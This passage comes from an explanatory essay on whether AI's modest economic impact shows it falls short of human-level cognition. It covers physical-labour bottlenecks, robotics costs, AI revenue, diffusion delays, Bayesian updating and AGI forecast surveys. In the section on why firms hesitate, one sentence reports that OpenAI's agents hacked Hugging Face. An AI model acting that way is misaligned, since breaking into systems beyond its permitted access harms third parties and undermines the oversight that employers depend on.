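All of these figures are poor matches for the question. Desk work and physical work both use capital and labour, so the capital and labour figures don't compare the two kinds of work. The skill comparison has a similar problem, since some skilled workers, such as electricians, work with their hands. Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital and labour figures are, if anything, too high for separate tasks, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other.

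Only the last row compares remote work with other work, and it relies heavily on evidence from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020. Barnett thinks much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. He concludes that remote work can replace in-person work quite easily, though he says to take the exact figure "with a huge grain of salt".

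The pandemic is weak evidence that desk work can replace physical work, because an accountant working from home still does the same job. Remote work showed only that offices mattered less than people had thought. The people who went home were also mostly those whose jobs allowed it, and large government payments kept up spending. Dingel and Neiman had warned against this kind of inference in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, writing that home-based and other jobs probably depend on each other in important ways.

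Barnett replies that if s was not high, the pandemic may instead show that far more than a third of work can be done remotely, in which case automating it would still have a very large effect. That is a fair point about a, but output still has a ceiling if s is below 1, even when a is large. If desk work made up 60% of the economy and s were 0.5, output would stop at 2.5 times its starting level unless people changed jobs.

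A single value of s may also be wrong for a change this big. A hospital can easily replace its first few thousand appointments with video calls. Once every suitable appointment has moved, extra video capacity adds nothing, because the remaining patients need someone to set a bone or take blood. So even a high estimate of s, if it comes from small shifts, is little help in predicting what would happen if desk work grew a thousandfold.

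A ceiling based on today's spending could be too low, however. When powered looms made cloth cheap during the Industrial Revolution, people wanted so much more of it that textiles grew as a share of the British economy. People today might likewise spend far more on things that can be made without physical work, such as films, games and private lessons.

### Could the mind supply its own hands?

This section has so far treated the amount of physical work as fixed, apart from people changing jobs. Many who expect explosive growth reject that assumption. For any s below 1, the ceiling on output rises in proportion to the amount of physical work, Z. A human-level AI might increase physical work in at least three ways.

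The quickest way for the AI to help with physical work is to direct people, as the paralysed chef directs her helper. Someone with little training could wear a camera and an earpiece and repair a boiler under the AI's instruction, leaving the difficult jobs to the few expert heating engineers. If such help, which requires no robots, made physical workers 30% more productive, the ceiling at s = 0.5 would rise from 1.54 to 2.0.

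The AI could also control robots. Mobile ALOHA's arms are crude, but a person controlling them could cook a three-course meal, while the robot's own software had trouble cooking a shrimp. Operating a robot from another city is remote work, so an AI that could do all remote work should be able to do that too. "No physical work" would then mean only that there were too few robots or that their hardware wasn't good enough. This depends on whether a human-level mind includes motor control, a point on which Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues.

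Finally, the AI could design better robots and better software for them. A commenter on Kording's newsletter argues that if robots mainly lack intelligence and their hardware is already good enough, a sufficiently intelligent AI should speed up robotics nearly as much as it speeds up desk work. A company could run a million copies of an AI that is a good engineer and have them work on grippers, motors and factory layouts at the same time. The first good robots could then help build more.

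Jones and Tonetti's own model gives this argument some support, because automation in it also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. When the whole economy in the model automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and incomes become infinite before 2060, which can't be a literal forecast. The result depends heavily on the last few human tasks, and if 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to a low rate. In a slower version, based on the history of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

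Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even Jones's fastest scenario is too slow. The post predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

### What would slow the robots down?

Making robots takes physical work, which is the kind that is scarce. People have to mine the metal, build the factories and connect the power, at least until robots can do those jobs too. Suppose robots did 1% as much physical work as people do, and that this amount doubled every two years. They would add about a third to the supply of physical work after ten years, and would overtake human workers after about 13. A shorter doubling time would reduce the wait, but for several years the robots would hardly raise the limit that scarce physical work puts on the economy.

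The price of AI work has fallen much faster than the price of robots. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. They put the average industrial robot at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, or one halving every 13 years or so. The robot figures come from a 2021 publication by an investment firm, so the 2025 price was a forecast, but even a large error would not close the gap. People designed the robots during this period, and prices might fall faster if AI did the engineering.

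More thinking can't speed up every part of robot development. An engineer can design a gripper in an afternoon, but finding out whether it survives a year of hot pans can take months, even with accelerated testing. If Physical Intelligence is right that robots mainly lack data about movement, someone also has to collect that data by moving real robots, although simulation can replace some of this work. The robots then need permission to operate from regulators, who can withdraw it later.

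Some work might stay with people even if robots became as dexterous as surgeons. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. Better robots could probably do the rewiring. But the kindergarten and the dementia care depend partly on whether families would accept a machine, and few people would pay to watch robots play professional football. If work that stayed with people made up 5% of the economy and everything else became unlimited, output would level off at about 3.6 times today's level with s at 0.3, and at 20 times with s at 0.5.

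## Does a small economic effect show that AI cognition is below human level?

A small economic effect is weak evidence against human-level cognition when a system has been on sale for only a few months, but it would be strong evidence if it persisted for ten years. The effect had also become harder to call small by late 2026, because the leading AI companies' sales had grown enormously, although most firms in one large survey still reported no effect on their profits.

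The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an AI system could think as well as a person and cost much less, employers would adopt it quickly and widely, and the economy would change a great deal.
2. The economy has changed only modestly.
3. So today's AI systems do not think as well as people.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A shortage of physical labor would limit growth however good AI became, so desk work is the fairest place to look for an effect.

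### An employee who never learns the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew one of the best-known versions of the argument from his attempts to use AI in his own business. Patel (2025) estimates that he spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which involve only text and should suit a language model well.

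It bothered him most that the models didn't improve with practice. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model what had been wrong with it, the next suggestion could be good, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. His human editors kept noticing small things about what the audience liked, and they became extremely good. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

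Patel compares the way people instruct a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, and when he fails too, the teacher improves the notes. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Tools that save a summary of earlier work have a similar weakness. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement he and the tool had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

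He therefore guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismissed the usual defence of the models, that any new technology takes time to spread, as "cope". He cited the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy almost immediately, and argued that a human-level AI should have an even easier time. It could read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy a model that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire.

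Patel doesn't think more specialised training will fill the gap. A biologist told him over dinner that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that his field could easily train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. Patel says people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these tasks.

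His explanation doesn't depend on economic data, so researchers can test it directly. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories already gives it some support. A test like Andrew Ng's, in which a supervisor corrects the machine over several days, would check it more thoroughly.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the June essay that the difference from human learning was one of degree. Models learn less from each correction and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving at both. He also thought that other weaknesses usually mattered more. Models in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer who had three hours to work, and he put this down mostly to confusion and poor handling of long tasks. (The three-hour figure is now far out of date.)

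Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different answer in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that few users of coding agents complained that the model didn't know their company. A programmer might need six months to learn a large program, while the model reads it at the start of each session. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already in the code. That is a strong reply, since a podcast host's taste in clips isn't stored in any file. Amodei expects AI to earn trillions of dollars without continual learning, but he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

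### Which of the sceptics' evidence is out of date?

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, made a similar case in October 2025 in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said people should think of an AI agent as an employee or intern, and that nobody was hiring agents in place of staff because "they just don't work". He said agents couldn't remember what they were told and were poor at using a computer, and he thought fixing these problems would take about ten years.

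Karpathy changed his mind about programming within a few months. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He still thought they needed people to provide direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*. His reversal shows how quickly a sound complaint about AI agents can go out of date, but it was about code, so it doesn't show that he also brought forward his date for AGI.

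Other sceptics made a simpler argument in 2025. They said that if AI systems could do the same intellectual work as people, the systems would be replacing workers or making them more productive, and neither was happening on a significant scale. Some of their best evidence came from a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. Patel raised the study with Amodei and added that the programmers had felt more productive. The experiment tested tools from early 2025, before the change that Karpathy describes, so it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. It still gives reason to be cautious about self-reports, including Amodei's statement that the tools make Anthropic's own staff much more productive.

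Patel also understated AI revenue. In December 2025, he wrote that AI companies earned "4 orders of magnitude" (10,000 times) less than they would if their models matched knowledge workers, whose pay he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If that pay totals $30 trillion, for example, a ten-thousandth of it is $3 billion. But OpenAI alone had reached an annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and Amodei gives $9 billion to $10 billion for Anthropic. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12.) Together, the two companies were earning about a thousandth of the knowledge workers' pay, roughly ten times the share Patel claimed at the time.

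### What AI companies earn and what their customers gain

Revenue has since grown much further. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). In late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reported a similar total for OpenAI. The Axios figure needs confirmation, because it comes from unnamed sources and another report only six weeks earlier put the total a little above $40 billion.

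If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.45% of that $30 trillion. Patel had expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and only after significant progress on continual learning. Revenue is well ahead of that forecast.

Some descriptions of the growth are misleading, though. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode, says that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, or 85-fold a year, which would make it as large as the world economy in 2028. The company's revenue rose from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $65 billion seven months later, which is equivalent to about 25-fold growth in a year. This is still extraordinary but much slower than 85-fold, and the rate over a short period is a poor guide to what comes next.

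Revenue is also a rough measure of how much work a system does. Suppose an AI system did the job of an employee who earns $80,000 a year, and competition between AI companies pushed its price down to $800 a year. The AI company's revenue would be 1% of the wages it had replaced, and most of the gain would go to employers and their customers. A system can therefore have a large economic effect while bringing in little revenue. High revenue can also overstate the effect, because a firm may be paying for experiments that never produce anything useful.

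Adoption has been slower than sales might suggest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Most American firms are small, so this count doesn't show what share of the country's work involves AI. It also treats a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around agents.

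McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, despite a year of better models and wider use. The question was fairly easy to say yes to, since an effect of any size counted.

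### From more code to more software

In programming, where AI is strongest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentions in his interview, helps to explain the gap between activity and releases. Speeding up one part of a job saves only the time that part used to take. If coding takes up a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that share 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the number of releases rises by a factor of:

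1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8)

With f at 0.36, this comes to 1.3, or 30% more releases. So the two figures are consistent if writing code is a little over a third of the work. That share is plausible, since programmers spend the rest of their time deciding what users need, testing, reviewing other people's changes and waiting for approval. But this is only an illustration, because the 180% is the top of a range.

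This result supports the sceptics more than the revenue figures do. Nearly all of that remaining work happens at a desk, and a mind at human level should be able to do most of it. If AI speeds up the typing but people still make the decisions, a likely reason is that AI isn't yet good enough at making them. But some companies require a person to approve every change, which would slow a human-level AI just as much.

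Patel had noticed the same pattern before the study appeared, and asked Amodei why there was no "renaissance of software" if the tools were so good. Amodei agreed that lines of code were a weak measure. He guessed that coding models were then speeding up the work overall by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

The missing downloads, by contrast, could reflect limited demand, which even a perfect AI programmer would face. People have only so much time for new apps, so a programmer who releases twice as many won't necessarily find twice as many users.

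### Jobs and national statistics

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen track American employment in jobs exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, shows no general loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Patel's explanation would predict something like this. New graduates mostly have knowledge from books, which a language model also has, while older colleagues know the firm's customers and remember why last year's plan failed. If models can't build up that kind of knowledge, they would threaten beginners' jobs first. But the gap could have other causes. Many of the exposed jobs are in technology, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards.

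Employment is also an unreliable sign of what AI can do, because firms choose how to use AI. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei saying that companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or "do more with the same amount of resources". A firm that chose the second option would keep all its staff even if AI had doubled each worker's output.

National productivity figures ought to pick up that extra output, but it would be hard to distinguish from other changes. Suppose, generously, that American firms accounted for the whole $135 billion of AI revenue and got $3 of extra output for every dollar they spent. That would be about $400 billion, or roughly 1.3% of an economy of just over $30 trillion. Spread over two years, it would add well under one percentage point to annual growth. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, for reasons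 such as recessions and shifts between industries. Building data centres also raises GDP, whether or not the models they run are useful. A good or bad year in the official figures therefore can't show how well AI systems think.

It is still fair to call AI's effect on the economy as a whole small, though not its effect on programming or on the AI companies themselves. Hardly any product has reached sales of this size so quickly, but the first premise predicts much more than a successful product. In the previous section's illustration, unlimited desk work raised output by about half even though physical work stayed fixed, and the effects so far are far smaller than that.

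### Why useful technology can take decades to spread

The first premise depends on firms adopting human-level AI quickly. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the reorganisation this takes, diffusion. It has sometimes been very slow.

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to produce large economic gains. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

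The delay came mostly from the need to rebuild factories and had little to do with the quality of the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when they put a small motor on every machine, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. That usually required a new building, and few owners would pull down a factory that still made money.

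Official statistics can also hide the early stages of a technology's economic effect. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out that firms adopting a major technology have to spend a lot on training staff and redesigning work. Suppose a company of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual jobs for a year to reorganise its records so that AI agents can use them. Its measured output falls, and the statistics don't count the reorganised records as a valuable asset. When the records start to pay off, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity, so its graph dips and then climbs like a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that counting such hidden assets for computers would put the 2017 level of US productivity 15.9% above the official figure.

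McKinsey's flat 37% is what one would expect either near the bottom of a J-curve or if agents were disappointing, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Sceptics can test the J-curve explanation, however, because it predicts that firms that started early will see their profits rise before the others do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe four stages that move at different speeds: inventing better models, building useful products, adopting those products, and adapting firms and institutions to them. A sudden jump in what models can do therefore need not cause a sudden jump in the economy. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but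 missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

In that example, doctors had good reason to be slow to use the tool because it didn't work well enough, which is Patel's point. But for the first few years, caution about a tool that does work would look the same from outside.

### Would a human-level AI have to wait?

Electricity is a poor comparison in one respect. Factories had to change to use electric motors because a motor couldn't take over a worker's job. But an AI with human-level cognition could work in an office built for people, where it would read the emails, join the calls and ask a colleague where the invoices are kept. The more closely an AI resembles a person, the less its employer needs to change. Byrnes's comparison with immigrants is therefore a serious problem for those who explain the small economic effect entirely by slow diffusion.

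Still, an immigrant, unlike an AI system, can sign a contract, hold a professional licence and be personally liable for her mistakes. If a hospital's AI prescribes the wrong dose, it may be legally unclear whether the hospital, the software company or the supervising doctor has to pay, and a cautious hospital will keep a doctor in charge until that is settled. California's order taking Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways shows how quickly a regulator can end a use that has already begun.

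An employer also has a much better idea of what could go wrong with a new accountant than with 1,000 copies of an AI agent that all share a weakness. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). A firm that kept such agents away from its payment system would be doing so because it doubted it could control them, and those doubts would grow if the agents became more capable.

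Amodei told Patel that an individual programmer can start using Claude Code at once, but a large company first has to get it past its legal, security and compliance staff, decide whether to spend perhaps $50 million, and plan its rollout to 3,000 programmers. He said big companies were still adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and called this "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to arrive, and possibly as many as five, even after models match the best human experts.

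A shortage of computing power could also delay AI's economic effect. AI companies have to order data centres a year or two before they need them. Amodei explained that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power and then earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He therefore orders less than his most optimistic forecast would justify. If a human-level system appeared sooner than its maker expected, there might be too few computers to meet demand, and its price would stay high, whereas the first premise assumes a low price.

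It is also unclear which humans the premise refers to. In a passage that appears in the written version of his December essay, reposted in Grilo (2026), *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, but not in the video, Patel says that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. In some projects one person's poor work can spoil the whole result, so a team gains little from an extra member of ordinary ability. Someone who compares AI with the median worker will then expect too much from it. This weakens the argument from small effects, because a system could match the median person and still disappoint many employers. But the puzzle remains, because employers pay many people of ordinary ability to do office work, and a much cheaper substitute would be worth a lot to them.

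The first premise is therefore doubtful as a general rule but fairly reasonable over the long run. A delay of one to five years is easy to believe, but a delay of 40 years, as with electricity, is much harder to believe for a system that could do an ordinary office job from its first week. Patel is also right that slow diffusion doesn't explain his own experience. He wanted the tools, had no compliance department to satisfy, spent 100 hours on them and still hired people.

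Amodei agreed with him on the larger point. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said, adding that if his "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, everyone in the room would know.

### Ability counts, even if nobody uses it

The slow-diffusion replies depend on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and deployment, which is where people use it. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, makes this distinction a rule under the heading "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Morris and colleagues write that one could define AGI by how much human labour it has replaced or by how much it would be capable of replacing. They choose the second because a ban, a lawsuit or an ethical objection could keep a system out of use without making it less capable.

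The rule is a sound way to define the word, but we can still use deployment as evidence of ability. A surgeon on a year's leave is still a surgeon, and nobody would doubt her skill because she hadn't operated that year. But if ten hospitals each gave her a trial and then declined to employ her, people would start to wonder. Similarly, we learn nothing about a model's ability from its absence from hospitals if a regulator has banned it there, but we learn quite a lot if thousands of firms have bought it, tried it and restricted it to drafting emails.

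Morris and colleagues also expect human-level cognition and a large economic effect to go together before long. They write that their "Competent" level "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved".

### How far should a small effect change someone's mind?

A small effect is possible whether or not AI has reached human level, so the argument works better with probabilities than with certainties. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new system has human-level cognition. She thinks that if it does, the chance of seeing only a small economic effect so far is 0.6, because firms are slow. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.9. Then she learns that the effect is small. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, her new probability is:

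(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

Her belief falls from 50% to 40%. That is a real change, but a modest one, because a small effect was likely either way.

Now suppose the system has been on sale for ten years. Firms have had time to rewrite contracts, train staff and retire old software, and courts have decided who pays for mistakes. If the system had human-level cognition, the chance of a small effect would now be perhaps 0.05. Her belief that it has human-level cognition then falls to about 5%. Throughout the table, the chance of a small effect from a system below human level stays at 0.9.

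| If the system has human-level cognition, the chance of a small effect is | Someone who started at 50% should now believe it at |
|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.05 | about 5% |

Nobody has measured these chances, and people may reasonably choose others. In the example, though, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how much time has passed. The same small effect is weak evidence in the first year and close to decisive in the tenth.

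The first row describes someone who thinks that a small effect is just as likely with human-level cognition as without it. Karpathy comes close to this view. He told Patel that he had looked for computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find them, because they spread so gradually that growth stayed on the same curve. He expects the same of AI. If he is right, an ordinary growth rate is no evidence about how well AI thinks. His criticism of agents in 2025 would then have to rest on what he saw them do, which is better evidence than growth figures.

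The ten years start at a different time for each model. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so nearly all the data on jobs, profits and adoption come from the use of earlier, weaker models and are not strong evidence against Astra. But a company that has already connected an older agent to its files, trained its staff and settled the legal questions can often switch to a better model in an afternoon, so each new model should show its effect sooner than the last one did. Five years of excellent models with little economic effect would be hard to explain by slow diffusion alone.

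It would also be a mistake to count disappointing figures for profits, jobs and productivity as independent evidence, because one cause, such as slow legal departments, could hold down all three. The second and third figures add much less than the first. Someone who applied the 0.6 and 0.9 three times, once for each figure, would lower her belief to about 23%, which is further than the evidence supports.

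An average over the whole economy may hide a large effect in a few places. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's June essay, argues that change will arrive very unevenly, because little happens in a given task until somebody works out how to make AI do it, and then the task is finished for good. That fits programming, where Andrej Karpathy dated the change to a single month. *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, in The Decoder, reports that he felt the models' intelligence was suddenly well ahead of the tools, working habits and organisations around them. Karpathy had been one of the leading sceptics, but he had come to think that, in programming at least, the rest of the system was holding the models back.

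Researchers can get better evidence without waiting ten years by giving an AI system a job themselves, which removes the delay in adoption and leaves mostly the question of ability. 80,000 Hours mentions a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If a system fails there, its supporters can't blame legal delays in adopting it. The programme treats the gap between performance on tidy tests and performance in messy work of this kind as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

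### Would a large effect prove human-level cognition?

A large economic effect would be stronger evidence for human-level cognition than a small one is against it, but it wouldn't be proof. If, as before, the chance of a small effect is 0.6 with human-level cognition and 0.9 without it, the chances of a large effect are 0.4 and 0.1. Someone who started at even odds and then saw a large effect should raise her probability of human-level cognition to 80%. If she thought the chance of a large effect without human-level cognition was 0.3, she should raise it only to about 57%.

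Systems with less than human-level cognition may also have large economic effects. Electric motors, shipping containers and spreadsheets all changed economies, and none of them can think. Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year with models that still fall short of AGI, which he defines as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Amodei puts the figure in the trillions, from models that may still have gaps.

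A company can also sell the same narrow skill a vast number of times. Patel noted in October 2025 that, apart from ordinary chat, AI companies' revenue came overwhelmingly from coding. An AI that did a fifth of the world's programming and nothing else would make its developers extremely rich, but it could not replace a call centre operator or an accountant. The spread of revenue across different kinds of work, and the amount of special training each kind had needed, would therefore be better evidence of general ability than total revenue.

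## How much do forecasts depend on whether physical skill is required?

Whether a definition of AGI requires physical skill often affects the forecast date less than other parts of the definition do. In one recent survey, two questions that both covered all physical work produced dates 56 years apart. A panel whose definition left out physical jobs gave a later date than forecasters whose definition required a robot to build a model car.

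### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy, has two long-running questions about AGI, and only the stronger one includes robotics. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the criteria for the weaker question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies those for the stronger one. Each question has four criteria, and a single system has to meet all of them.

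| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch the machine out |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short questions that test common sense | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam-style test, and 90% on average |
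| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware |
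| Who can do this? | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians are a little over four years apart, but robotics can't explain the whole gap, because every other row differs too. The longer Turing test alone might account for much of it.

A question with several criteria resolves only when a system has met the last of them. If T stands for the date of each achievement, then:

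T(question) = max(T(conversation), T(knowledge), T(programming), T(model car))

Suppose AI passes the long Turing test in 2031 and builds the car in 2032. Dropping the car requirement would bring the AGI date forward by one year. If AI built the car in 2030 instead, dropping the requirement would make no difference.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters expect the car task or the long conversation to be the last criterion met. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 in August 2025, and September 2032 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. By July it was still in the autumn of 2032. AI improved a great deal at exams and programming in that time, so the date should probably have moved earlier if those criteria had been holding it back. But forecasters may have already expected the improvement.

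The forecasters are also very unsure of the date. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that it would fall before late November 2027 and a 25% chance that it would fall after December 2041. That 14-year range is more than three times the gap between their forecasts for the two questions.

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a count by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick in which AI had met all of the weaker question's criteria except the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Those are three different models, though a newer one could probably do all three. If he is right, the August 2028 date is mainly a forecast about one video game, including whether anyone will bother to test a suitable model on it. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, but those are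 turn-based, whereas Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time.

Neither question requires driving or cooking. Assembling the model car is delicate work with many small parts, but it is done on a table without heat, and developers could train a robot for it in a laboratory. A system could therefore meet all the criteria for the "first general AI system" and still be unable to make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

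### Every task or every job?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

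Both definitions include cooking, driving and all other physical work. For both, respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

| Survey | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
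| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These gaps are strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much.

The order of the questions may have contributed. Before the main question, people who were asked about occupations estimated dates for four particular jobs and then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, so they had just been thinking about the hardest case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Respondents were instructed to disregard adoption, but some may have ignored this.

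In 2023, another change of wording doubled the forecast time to high-level machine intelligence, although the definition stayed the same. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of its arrival reached 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and their answers implied 34 years. The 17-year difference is about four times the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

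AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and uses a different statistical method. It estimates a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. The well-known date of 2047 is therefore only one summary of these researchers' forecasts.

The latest survey results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the progress that earlier sections describe. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journal that the team drew its list from.

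### When did researchers expect robots to fold laundry?

The 2023 survey also covered 39 individual tasks and four occupations. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The table shows the main physical milestones, with two kinds of desk work for comparison. Some dates are ranges based on the order of the milestones in Grace and colleagues' chart.

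| Milestone | Even odds in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | By 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | By 2033 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, with a two-legged robot | By 2033 |
| Fully automate lorry driving | Mid-2030s |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Between 2033 and 2045 |
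| Routinely prove new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 |
| Fully automate surgery | After 2050 |
| Fully automate AI research | Later than surgery |

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the date for theorems as 22 years after the survey.

These researchers gave earlier dates for lorry driving and house wiring than for their own profession, which is mostly desk work. They may know the difficulties of AI research better than those of wiring a house. Still, the dates for lorry drivers, surgeons and shop assistants were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 one, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

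The forecast for mathematics already looks too late. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 less than three years after the survey, although the milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems. The laundry forecast could still turn out about right. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folds shirts about as well as skilled people controlling the same robot arms, but the milestone is to match a shop employee folding by hand.

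### How can a definition without a body give a later date?

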